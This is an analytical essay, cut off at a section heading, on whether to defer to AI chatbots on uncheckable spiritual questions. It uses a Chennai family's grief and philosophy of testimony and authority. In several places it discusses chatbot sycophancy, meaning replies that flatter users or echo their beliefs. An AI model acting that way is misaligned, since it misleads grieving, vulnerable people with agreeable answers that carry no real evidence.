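# How much to trust AI on questions whose answers cannot be checked

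## What deference means when no answer can be checked

People now ask AI chatbots whether the dead live on, what God wants and what their lives are for. Philosophers have long studied when it is reasonable to believe something because someone else says so, and engineers have studied when to trust autopilots and factory controllers. Both groups usually assume that somebody can, at least in principle, compare the source's answers with the truth. An uncheckable question is one for which there is no agreed way to tell whether an answer is correct. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much weight an AI's reply deserves.

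*Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a family in Chennai, India, who lost a 27-year-old woman in a car crash in Alaska in 2024. They asked why this had happened to people with such "immense faith in God". The woman's aunt, a yoga instructor called Kripa Vaidyanathan, helped her grieving sister meet a well-known guru. He told the sister that the death was the work of karma and that she should use it to connect with her inner nature. Vaidyanathan thought this was cruel. The family then turned to chatbots, and Vaidyanathan found it easier to look for "answers and peace of mind" there because ChatGPT was not judging them. They have since found a guru they consider compassionate, but his time is limited, while a chatbot is available at any hour.

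Wanting answers is different from wanting peace of mind. A mother knows whether a conversation calmed her, but feeling calmer is not evidence of whether karma had anything to do with the crash. Bharath does not report what ChatGPT replied or whether anyone in the family believed it, so the case does not prove that they deferred to a machine, though it is a clear example of people in a position to do so.

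### Testimony, deference and authority

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for being told something, as a source of belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, it happens whenever one person tells another something, not only in court. Whether a chatbot can testify depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* collects several, some of which require the speaker to be competent on the matter or to intend that the audience believe in that competence. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's account has a separate clause for the hearer, which is met if the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey some information, whatever the speaker meant by it. A mother reading a chatbot's reply on her phone fits this clause fairly well, provided that a program's output counts as an act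 of communication. The hearer's side matters most here because the problem is what she should believe.

Deference is believing something, wholly or partly, because a source says so rather than because one sees the reasons for it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the full version a precise form. He defers completely to his local weather forecaster, so if her probability for rain is 60 percent, his is 60 percent too. For any claim H, and any set of probabilities P′ that the adviser might have:

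P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

This means trusting both the forecaster's information and the way she reasons from it. It is possible to trust her reasoning without trusting that she has all the relevant information. Suppose Elga has secretly been seeding the clouds and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5 percent. He should adopt the probability she would reach if she knew what he knows, rather than copy hers. This replaces the right-hand side with P′(H | X), where X is his extra information. Elga calls an adviser treated in this way a "guru". The sister in Chennai also has plenty of extra information. She knows her daughter, and she has a religious life that a chatbot has access to only through what she types.

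Elga thinks full deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because nobody can be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers. Distrusting an adviser who says something absurd works for weather, because nearly everyone agrees on which forecasts are absurd. It works much less well for religion, where rebirth is obvious to some people and absurd to others.

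Partial deference means moving toward an adviser's view without fully adopting it, as when someone who is 50 percent sure of a claim moves to 70 percent after hearing an adviser put it at 90. How far to move depends on how good the adviser's judgment is. Elga offers no substantive answer on how to rate an adviser, calling it a huge and domain-specific matter. People can rate forecasters and dentists, if imperfectly, by seeing how things turn out, but rating an adviser on the afterlife is harder because no one can check the answers.

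Expertise would make a source worth deferring to, and *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) defines expertise in terms of truth. An expert in a domain has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than the vast majority of people, holds a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms, and has the skills to reach true answers to new questions. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or not. Under the truth-based definition, whether anyone is an expert on life after death depends on facts no one can check, so people can observe only who has a reputation for expertise.

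Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert". He separates a field's primary questions, the ones its students most want answered, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent people think of them. An expert in the weaker sense knows the secondary material thoroughly but may still be wrong on the primary questions. A chatbot could plausibly be this kind of expert on the afterlife. It could explain what Hindu, Christian and materialist writers have argued and how they have answered one another. A patient reader could check that account in a library, but doing so would not help settle whether the dead live on.

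The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an epistemic authority as someone who is both an expert in a domain and your superior in it. Its example is a botanist with a doctorate who identifies a plant as Pacific poison oak, in contrast to a neighbour who knows a bit about plants. The case is easy partly because a mistake about poison oak can be discovered when someone gets a rash.

### Calibration, trust and automation bias

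A source that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if its confidence is a good guide to when it is right. A source is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives probability p, a share p are true. If a calibrated chatbot marks 200 claims as 80 percent likely, about 160 of them should be true. Calibration makes Elga's full deference sensible, since a person who knows that a source is calibrated, and has nothing else to go on, can adopt its probability. But a calibrated source can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could announce a 30 percent chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated.

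Testing whether an AI is calibrated requires knowing the correct answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared how people used a calibrated AI assistant, right on 71 percent of the problems, and an overconfident one, right on 64 percent. The researchers could tell the two apart because they knew the correct answer to each problem. If a chatbot put the chance of an afterlife at 30 percent, a researcher could collect other claims it rated 30 percent likely, on subjects such as history or medicine, and count how many were true. That would test its calibration on those subjects, but applying the result to the afterlife would take a further argument.

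*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and machines, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

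Lee and See also describe trust by its functional specificity, which is high when a person's trust matches the capabilities of particular parts of a system and low when the person has one level of trust for the whole system. This distinction matters a good deal for chatbots because the same program may quote scripture accurately but have no special way of knowing whether it is true.

They also sort the grounds of trust into performance (what the system does and how well it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). On an uncheckable question there is no record of performance, so people rely on the other two. Vikas Sahu, who founded GitaGPT, a chatbot on which AI avatars of Lord Krishna give advice, told Bharath that he trusts it because it is based on the word of God. "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" he asked. This is an argument from process,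 but a language model composes the replies, so they do not automatically inherit Krishna's reliability.

The best-known form of overtrust is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people make both kinds of error when a decision aid is imperfect. In religious matters, errors of omission are easier to overlook. If a reply about karma leaves out a rival reading from within the same tradition, the reader may never learn that it exists. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people discount a machine's advice even when it is good.

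### Why nobody can count the errors

Researchers studying AI advice have mostly moved from asking people how much they trust a system to measuring how they use its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies. Over-reliance is usually defined as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In 20 of the studies, people first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then gave a final one. The informative cases are those where the person and the AI disagree at first. Someone who switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one has over-relied, and someone who keeps a wrong answer when the AI is right has under-relied.

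*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured deference to AI in a question-answering game whose answers could be checked. Teams failed to take up correct AI advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right. Each team had two AIs, and when one of them agreed with the team's wrong answer, the rate of failing to take up correct advice rose to 64.5 percent. The players took the agreement as confirmation, and only the answer key showed that it was misleading them.

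Without an answer key, neither error rate can be calculated. An observer could still record how often people agree with a chatbot about the afterlife and how often they change their minds after reading its reply. Raees and Papangelis found eight studies that reported each of these figures, and they point out that neither shows whether the reliance was appropriate. If a mother drops her belief in karma after talking to ChatGPT, an observer can record that she changed her mind, but can't classify the change as over-reliance or correct reliance without knowing whether karma is real.

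Because the answers can't be checked, critics who say that people rely too much on AI for spiritual guidance can't cite an error rate, and defenders can't cite a low one. The critics may mean that people trust AI more than they have reason to, which can be true even when the right answer is unknown. Someone who decides whether God exists by tossing a coin is being unreasonable even if the coin happens to give the right answer. Or the critics may mean that relying on AI harms people, which researchers can study directly.

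### Four kinds of question

Some questions about faith and meaning are harder to check than others, and for different reasons. Some concern facts that nobody knows how to test, such as whether the dead live on in some form.

Some questions are about what a text or a tradition teaches, and their answers can be partly checked. The monk Brother Govindananda told Bharath that his order, the Self-Realization Fellowship, wants guardrails so that AI draws on the teachings of the order's founder, Paramahansa Yogananda, instead of hallucinating answers. A reader with Yogananda's books can catch an invented teaching. An interpretation is harder to check, because communities differ in how they read a text. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion, argues in the same report that a sacred text needs "a community and a context that interprets it".

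Questions of value are another kind whose answers cannot be checked. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a friend's word clearly justifies believing that a taco truck is open, but much less clearly justifies believing that eating its carne asada is morally wrong. People can check a moral argument's consistency and factual assumptions, but they have no agreed procedure for checking its conclusion, and some doubt that moral facts exist.

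Finally, the answers to some questions depend partly on the person asking. What my life is for may depend on what I love, what I have promised and what I am prepared to take on. The asker has evidence that no adviser has, and perhaps some say in the answer, although people can misjudge their own lives.

The Chennai family's question, why this happened to them, contains all four.

| Part of the question | Kind | What anyone could check |
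|---|---|---|
| Did karma or God bring about the crash? | Fact with no available test | The physical causes of the crash, and nothing beyond them |
| Does Hindu tradition teach that such a death is the work of karma? | What a tradition teaches | What the texts and commentators say, though not whose reading is right |
| Should the guru have told a grieving mother so? | Value | Whether it hurt her, though not whether it was wrong |
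| What should she do with her grief and her faith now? | Depends partly on the asker | In part, how her choices sit with her over time |

The guru combined several of these kinds of claim when he asserted the cause of a death, relied on a doctrine to explain it, and gave advice. Vaidyanathan's complaint was narrower and concerned a matter of value. She said she understood how karma works but objected to saying this to someone in fresh mourning. A chatbot can mix the kinds just as easily in one fluent paragraph. If it quotes the Bhagavad Gita correctly, the reader can confirm the verse and may, because of that, also trust a sentence about the crash that nobody can confirm.

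There are four main positions on how much weight such replies deserve. The first treats a sufficiently capable AI as an authority whose word should replace the asker's own reasons rather than add to them, which philosophers call preemption. The second, more cautious position counts the AI's answer as one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Philosophers also debate these two views outside the context of AI, and Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, asks which better explains why an authority's word is worth more than anyone else's. The third position is to consider the AI's reasons without deferring to its verdicts. Its supporters can draw on the philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls pessimists, who see something wrong with relying on another's say-so in moral matters. The fourth leaves authority with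 religious traditions and their teachers, as Govindananda does when he says that technology cannot replace "humans and souls". One person could hold different positions on different parts of the same question, such as by trusting a chatbot for the wording of a verse but only a guru for what to do next.

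## The case for treating a capable AI as an authority

The case for letting an AI's view replace one's own draws on political philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1988), Joseph Raz asked how it could be rational to obey someone instead of acting on one's own judgment. He answered that an authority can help people do what they already have reason to do. A government has authority over a citizen if she would follow her own reasons better by obeying its directives than by deciding alone. The directives then replace those reasons in her decisions, or "preempt" them, in Raz's word.

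The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she explains that she wanted to show that people who value autonomy can still rationally believe on authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church. Baril's review of the book, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, divides the argument into four stages. First, a person can't prove that her memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, so she has to trust them. Second, other people's faculties are much like hers, so consistency commits her to trusting theirs as well. Third, some of those people are better placed than she is to get the truth, and she should replace her own judgment with theirs. Fourth, some of them are authorities on morals and religion.

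Zagzebski gives two tests for when to believe on authority, and meeting either is enough. A person meets the first if she judges that she is more likely to reach a true belief by believing what the authority believes than by trying to figure it out herself. She meets the second if she judges that the authority's belief is more likely to survive her own later reflection. Either judgment must be conscientious, which means she uses her faculties as well as she can to find the truth.

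Under preemption, a person can remember her own reasons but doesn't weigh them. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018), a critique of the theory, repeats Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver knows she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but if she accepts the law's authority, she stops because the light is red, without weighing these things.

In religion the authority is usually a community. It has authority for a person if she judges that following its practices and believing its teachings will survive her reflection better than what she could work out without it. She may still decide that her Church is wrong about a teaching, but if she does this often, she will have less reason to think it the better guide in general. Zagzebski doesn't think believers compare how confident they are in each religion. They invest themselves in one, and nobody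 claims to be 70 percent sure of one religion and 68 percent sure of another. She also accepts that testimony can give people moral beliefs but not moral understanding.

Her theory allows machines to be authorities, since she counts a GPS system as one for the driver who follows it. It is a weaker authority than a person, because trust between two people adds something that a navigation system lacks. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues instead that people don't usually treat calculators, maps or clocks as epistemic authorities, because these have no expertise, judgment or responsibility, and people base their trust in them on experience. On either view, a driver can judge her GPS by whether it takes her to the right place.

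### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption is arithmetical. Suppose you and an authority answer a long list of yes/no questions. The authority is right 90 percent of the time, you are right 70 percent of the time, and your errors are independent, meaning you are equally likely to be wrong on a question whether or not the authority is.

| | You are right | You are wrong |
|---|---|---|
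| Authority is right | 63% | 27% |
| Authority is wrong | 7% | 3% |

You and the authority disagree on 34 percent of the questions, with the authority right on 27 percent and you right on 7 percent. If you always adopt its answer, you will be right 90 percent of the time. If you overrule it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, you gain 3.5 points where it was wrong and lose 13.5 points where it was right, so your accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent.

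Raz had in mind someone who makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's view extra weight. When the extra weight doesn't change her answer, she still makes mistakes at her old rate, so she would do better to follow the authority every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which subjects predict whether a green or a red light will flash next, and the green one flashes 75 percent of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green about 75 percent of the time, so they are right only 62.5 percent of the time.

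The argument assumes that you can't tell which disagreements to overrule. Overruling the authority makes you more accurate only if you are right in more than half of the cases you pick, and in this example you are right in 7 of every 34 disagreements, about a fifth. Lackey suggests better policies, such as following the authority except when you are certain it is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and that their certainty may come from knowing too little about the subject. That seems right for medicine, but it is harder to say for religion, where nobody can count how often certainty misleads people.

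Lackey's other point, that you can always follow an authority without setting your own reasons aside, is harder to answer. You could weigh everything and give the authority so much weight that you always adopt its answer. The table supports her. When you and the authority agree, the shared answer is right in 63 cases out of 66, or about 95 percent. When you disagree, the authority is right about 79 percent of the time. Someone who ignored her own opinion would be 90 percent confident in both situations, which is too low when she and the authority agree and too high when they disagree.

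Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* avoids this problem by not treating the two opinions as independent. A pupil, Sara, learns that, according to Einstein, it is not always true that two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too and reasoned about it better than she can. If she adds her own experience to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice or weighs it badly, and she moves away from a judgment she considers better than her own. I find this a better argument for full preemption than Raz's, but it works only if the expert has taken the layperson's evidence into account.

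Belief, unlike action, also allows a third option, which is to suspend judgment. The philosopher Arnon Keren used this against Zagzebski, arguing that a layperson who disagrees with an expert can sometimes avoid error by believing neither side. Zagzebski replied that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that the layperson should then do the same. By the same reasoning, if a very capable AI judged the evidence about an afterlife inconclusive, a user who accepted its authority would have to give up her confidence that the dead live on, or that they don't.

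### From experts to artificial authorities

An epistemic authority is supposed to know more than you do, and knowing something involves believing it, but language models may have no beliefs. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) lists three solutions that the philosopher Rico Hauswald considered in 2025: deny that language models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs or similar states, or change the definition of an authority. Hauswald chose the third. On his account, users defer to a language model when they take its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to believe what those outputs suggest. This deference is justified only if the outputs are reliably related to the truth.

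Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that Hauswald reached his definition of an authority by observing that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or don't testify. Bell thinks that revising definitions does little to answer the important questions, such as when to rely on an AI, and would rather reason about an AI as if it were a human witness. I think Hauswald does remove one obstacle. If his definition is right, having no beliefs doesn't disqualify a chatbot from being an authority on the afterlife, though it would still have to be reliable on that subject.

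In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies preemption to artificial authorities and calls the result AI Preemptionism. Lange rejects the view in favour of weighing the AI's output with other evidence, but explains its appeal. Some AI systems outperform doctors at reading scans, don't get tired, and improve much faster than a human expert can.

The strongest version of this case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, from *Superintelligence* (2014). *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises it as a rule of thumb that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. If that premise holds for religious questions, the track-record argument completes the case for deferring on those too. But a superintelligence might reason better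 than we do on every subject and still have no more evidence than we have about what happens after death.

### Where the 90 percent could come from

One possible reason to trust an AI's judgment over your own on questions whose answers nobody has ever checked is its success at reasoning that people can check. In October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of computation, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. A system that can construct such a proof can probably also spot a fallacy in an argument about God, and I count that as real evidence that it is good at judging such arguments.

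It is weaker evidence about the conclusions. Lean can check a proof because mathematicians agree on which starting points and steps to allow. Disagreements about the afterlife are mostly about the starting points, such as whether a mind can exist without a brain, or whether a vision of a dead relative is evidence of anything. Two equally good reasoners who start from different answers to these questions can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that even in mathematics an answer is fragile if it comes without steps that people can follow, and that at the frontier somebody very skilled has to check it. Nobody has the skill to check an answer about karma that way.

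A second possible reason to treat a chatbot as an authority is that its training covers more scripture, theology and philosophy than any person could read. This makes it look like Einstein in Sara's case, an expert who has already considered what the layperson knows. But Grundmann's argument applies only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that different responses to the same evidence could be equally rational. Grundmann expects these conditions to hold in most dealings with experts. They seem much less likely to hold for the grieving mother in Chennai, who has her own experience of prayer and of her daughter, and who might reasonably think that sensible people can differ about God.

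Hexsel defends a version of preemption but does not extend it to philosophy, because most philosophers probably don't hold a substantial number of true beliefs in their own field. If reading philosophy doesn't make a person an authority on God, it is unclear why it would make an AI one. Zagzebski, by contrast, holds that another person's belief is always some reason to share it, and she bases an argument for God's existence on how many people believe in God. An AI might be very good at surveying that kind of evidence. This would help most where religious traditions agree and least where they contradict each other, as they do over rebirth.

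The third possible reason is that an AI has no personal stake in the answer. Lange mentions freedom from social and economic pressure as one of the attractions of artificial authorities. A guru may want disciples, and a priest who stops believing may lose his home and his friends. A chatbot has no such stake, although the company that sells it does. But removing a bias makes a source more reliable only if the source also has some way of getting the answer right, which a coin toss, for example, does not.

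A defender can fairly respond that preemption requires only that the AI be more reliable than you, not that it be right 90 percent of the time. If it is right 55 percent of the time on such questions and you are right 52 percent of the time, you still do best by following it. But you should be only 55 percent confident in its answer, which is close to having no opinion. Even that small advantage is a guess, because on a question that nobody can check, the AI could also be right less often than you.

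Zagzebski's second test doesn't rely on numbers, and I think it offers the best argument for AI authority. She argues that nobody can step outside her own faculties to check them, so the only ultimate test of any belief is whether it survives reflection. If so, religious questions are less unusual than they look. Someone who finds over many months that what she learns from a chatbot about grief and God holds up against her experience could then judge it an authority in the same way a Catholic judges the Church to be one.

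### Corrupt and predatory authorities

Lackey's main objection is to this test. Someone brought up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings survive her reflection better than anything she works out alone. They survive because the group has shaped the beliefs she reflects with. The more closed the community, the better its teachings will survive. A chatbot can produce the same effect with a single user, especially if it is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter her. An answer fitted to what she already thinks will easily survive her reflection.

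Zagzebski says that communities must listen to criticism from outside, and a chatbot user could do the same by talking to other people. She also says that an authority can lose its standing by making an outrageous claim, as when a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey answers that a patient who reacts this way is weighing the doctor's word against what she already knows, which preemption was supposed to rule out. Grundmann agrees, and holds that a layperson may reject an expert's outrageous claim only for reasons from outside the expert's field. Otherwise, she should remember that outrageous claims can be true. For example, most people find it absurd, until they do the calculation, that adding 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator would let it stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round.

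There is no such calculation for rebirth. It is also hard to say where the field of religion ends. If a chatbot told the mother in Chennai that her daughter's death was a punishment, she might reject the claim because it is cruel. I can't tell whether Grundmann's rule would allow this, because a moral objection to a religious claim could count as coming from outside the field or from inside it.

Lange thinks that artificial authorities make it harder to notice when something has gone wrong, because they don't show hesitation or self-doubt and their reasoning is inaccessible. This is too strong for current chatbots, which often hedge and can display reasoning before they answer. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that displayed reasoning can itself make people see a model as their superior and defer to it. Lackey also warns that someone who loses faith in an authority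 after years of relying on it will have gathered no evidence of her own, heard few opposing views and had little practice in weighing them. A chatbot user could end up in the same position without losing faith, if the company replaced the model with one that answered differently.

Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, adds the case of experts who abuse their position. One of her examples, which Hexsel discusses in detail, is an American gynaecologist who sexually assaulted patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice, preemption seems to require her to believe him, because the claim falls within his field. Hexsel replies that the patient can work out without medical knowledge that an honest doctor and a predator would both call the procedure standard, so his saying it is no evidence that he is honest.

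This is a good reply, and it answers the worst version of the objection to preemption. It also gives chatbot users a reason for caution. If a chatbot would tell any grieving mother that her child is at peace, whether or not the dead live on, then its saying so is no evidence that they do. She can see this without knowing any theology, so even a strict defender of preemption should let her take it into account.

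### Understanding, expertise and indifference to truth

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger (2016) calls Zagzebski's view "Hobbesian" and argues that it is most clearly wrong when a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. For example, a woman might think for years about why a good God would allow suffering, reach a view she can explain, and then learn that an authority holds it too. Under preemption, she should replace her reasons with the fact that the authority agrees, which would leave her with the same belief but a worse understanding of it.

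Grundmann's version of preemption softens this, since a person keeps her own reasons and only stops using them to decide whether the belief is true. She can still use them to understand it. But that is a strange way to hold a religious conviction. Baril suggests that working out moral and religious beliefs through one's own understanding may be part of living well. If so, a belief taken on authority might hold up less well when some people reflect on it than one they had reached themselves. A person who got the right answer about what to do with her life but didn't understand it would have missed much of what she wanted.

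Other critics deny that accuracy is enough to make an AI an authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack however accurate their predictions. They allow that a person who uses an AI system well can form a hybrid with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. On that view, a theologian working with a chatbot might qualify. IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from a biomedical ethics institute in Zurich, adds that the argument covers large language models, which can have at most weak authority in certain contexts.

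Mizrahi argues that language models are "bullshit machines", in Harry Frankfurt's philosophical sense of producing speech without concern for whether it is true. Mizrahi adds that they can't take responsibility for what they produce. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* responds that a language model is a formal system whose outputs are not assertions, so the charge wrongly treats it as a failed speaker. That may clear ChatGPT of bullshitting, but it hardly helps the case for its authority, since it would be odd to defer to a text that asserts nothing about God.

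A better response to these critics is that it is sensible to believe a thermometer even though it understands nothing, doesn't care about the truth and can't take responsibility. I think this is correct where accuracy can be measured. If a program identifies tumours better than any radiologist, a patient has good reason to trust it whether or not it understands what a tumour is. But people trust thermometers because somebody has compared them with other thermometers. When nobody can make such a comparison, people have to rely on other signs, such as whether a source understands the subject and is trying to get it right. Mizrahi and Ferrario and his co-authors say language models lack these qualities, so their objections are stronger for questions about the afterlife than for questions about medicine.

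## The case for weighing an AI's answer as one piece of evidence

The total evidence view, unlike preemption, treats an expert's word as one reason to weigh with everything else a person knows. Lackey, who defends this view, compares experts in general to expert witnesses at trials. Each side often brings its own expert, and the jury's job is to weigh their testimony with the rest of the evidence, rather than let it settle the case.

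Religious authorities often contradict one another, and people can handle this better by weighing the answers as evidence than by preemption, which means letting an authority's answer replace their own reasons. If a guru and a chatbot disagree about karma, a woman who lets each of them replace her own reasons can't choose between them, because choosing would mean weighing one against the other. Lackey adds that if nothing may count against an authority's answer now, no later discovery can count against it either.

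Someone who treats an expert's view as one piece of evidence can still give it a lot of weight. Lackey imagines a woman who takes her doubts about God to her pastor. The woman may give the pastor's view far more weight than that of a friend she respects. But if she has been struggling to reconcile God with the world's suffering, Lackey thinks it would be odd for her to believe in God simply because the pastor said so.

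The philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople often can't weigh what experts tell them, so they have to rely on experts blindly. A juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue has no evidence of her own to weigh against a forensic scientist's report. Lackey replies that the juror may still have plenty of evidence about the scientist, such as the scientist's record in earlier cases, and that trusting the scientist on that basis is a way of weighing evidence. This reply works for gunshot residue, but the grieving mother in Chennai has no evidence about how often a chatbot is right about the dead. Lackey suggests that people who can't tell which adviser is reliable can still tell which one explains things clearly and listens well. Those are good reasons to prefer an adviser, but someone who is wrong about rebirth can explain it as clearly as someone who is right.

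### Lange's four conditions

Lange applies the total evidence view to AI. When a user recognises an AI as an authority in some domain, its output is what Lange calls a "contributory reason". Lange then gives a rule for when to defer. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of these conditions holds:

- The claim lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
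- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers. This makes Lange's view closer to preemption than its name suggests. A doctor using a well-tested program to read scans will accept its verdict if she finds that none of the conditions holds. Unlike a preemptionist, she has to keep checking whether any of them holds. Lange thinks the checking preserves her skills. It also gives people a reason, independent of morality or politics, to keep humans in charge, because somebody has to notice when the program meets cases it can't handle reliably.

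Validating an AI means comparing its answers with correct ones, and nobody can do that for an uncheckable question. So no AI, however capable, can be validated on whether the dead live on. If someone found a way to validate an AI on that question, it would be checkable.

Some of the other conditions will often hold too. The mother has memories of her daughter that she may never have typed into a chatbot. Researchers cited by Bharath note that AI often agrees with its users rather than challenging them, which is the kind of bias Lange has in mind. But even an unbiased chatbot whose user had told it everything would fail on the question of domain.

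Under Lange's rule, people shouldn't defer to an AI about the afterlife, but the rule leaves open whether to give its answer a little weight or none. The definition of a contributory reason covers only recognised authorities, and Lange expects few current AI systems to qualify, even on subjects where people can check the answers. The closest to qualifying are narrow systems, such as medical imaging programs that have passed rigorous clinical trials. Lange considers it irrational to defer to a system that hasn't shown itself reliable, but people can give a source some weight without deferring to it, as a juror can with a witness.

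People give some weight to untested sources, usually because they have tested similar ones. You might trust a stranger's directions to the station, for example, because other strangers' directions have usually been right. Nobody has a record like that for sources on the afterlife, so whether a chatbot's answer about it deserves any weight depends on whether the chatbot would be more likely to give that answer if it were true than if it were false.

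### How far one answer should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 50 percent means odds of 1, and a belief of 80 percent means odds of 4. For a claim H and a reply R:

odds of H after R = odds of H before R × P(R | H) / P(R | not H)

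The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the reply is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

Suppose a woman is 50 percent sure that the dead live on. She asks a chatbot that would say "yes" 80 percent of the time if they do and 78 percent of the time if they don't, and it says "yes". The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.78, or about 1.026, so her odds go from 1 to 1.026 and her belief rises from 50 to 50.6 percent. To reach 90 percent, she would need 87 such answers from sources independent of one another.

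A chatbot that usually says "yes" whatever the truth will usually be right if the answer is yes, but its "yes" gives her almost no evidence, so the 80 percent is not a measure of reliability. A "no" would be stronger evidence. Its probability is 20 percent if the dead live on and 22 percent if they don't, so it would lower her belief to 47.6 percent, a change nearly four times as large as the one a "yes" would produce. If chatbots tend to comfort the bereaved, an uncomforting answer is better evidence than a comforting one.

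The effect also depends on where she starts.

| Belief before the reply | After a ratio of 1.026 | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2% | 18.2% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 94.7% | 98.9% |

A language model's answers about the afterlife can draw only on what people have written and what its users tell it. If people would have written much the same things whether or not the dead live on, the ratio will be close to 1 however intelligent the model is.

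A believer in revelation will say that people would not have written the same scriptures if the teachings were false. If God inspired the Gita, the text exists partly because its teaching is true, so a model trained on it has some connection to the truth, and the ratio could be well above 1. But most of the evidence would then come from the Gita, which the believer had already taken into account. The chatbot would add only what it had found in texts or arguments new to her. A materialist, who thinks people would have written scriptures either way, will put the ratio near 1. The two disagree about how much the chatbot's answer is worth because they already disagree about religion.

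### When several sources agree

A person who doubts one chatbot can ask others. Suppose she thinks "yes" is 50 percent likely to be correct, and then three chatbots answer "yes". Each answer has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning the chatbot is twice as likely to answer "yes" when that is correct as when it is not. The ratios multiply if the chatbots are independent, meaning that once the truth is known, one chatbot's answer doesn't help predict another's. Her odds then become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or about 89 percent.

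If the three are copies of one source, the second and third would repeat the first whether the claim was true or false, so those two each have a ratio of 1. Her odds become 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, and her belief should rise only to 67 percent, the same as if she had asked once.

Most real cases fall in between. If each later source had a ratio of 1.2 given what the first one said, the odds would be 2.88 and the belief 74 percent. Chatbots from different companies belong in this range because models tend to share errors. A chatbot's answer may also depend on a guru's if the chatbot has learned from the guru's books.

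A chatbot's answer can also come from the user herself. If the mother types that she still feels her daughter near her, a sycophantic chatbot is equally likely to agree whether or not it is true, so its reply has a likelihood ratio of 1. If she treats the reply as support, she counts her own feeling twice.

The same arithmetic shows that Sara can weigh her everyday experience against Einstein's verdict without counting it twice. Grundmann gave the risk of double counting as an argument for preemption. But once Sara knows Einstein's verdict, her experience is about as probable if he is right as if he is wrong, so weighing it makes no difference. To do this, she has to know roughly what Einstein took into account. That is much harder to judge with a chatbot, and a user could easily count the same scripture once when she reads it and again when the chatbot relies on it.

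### Adopting the source's probability

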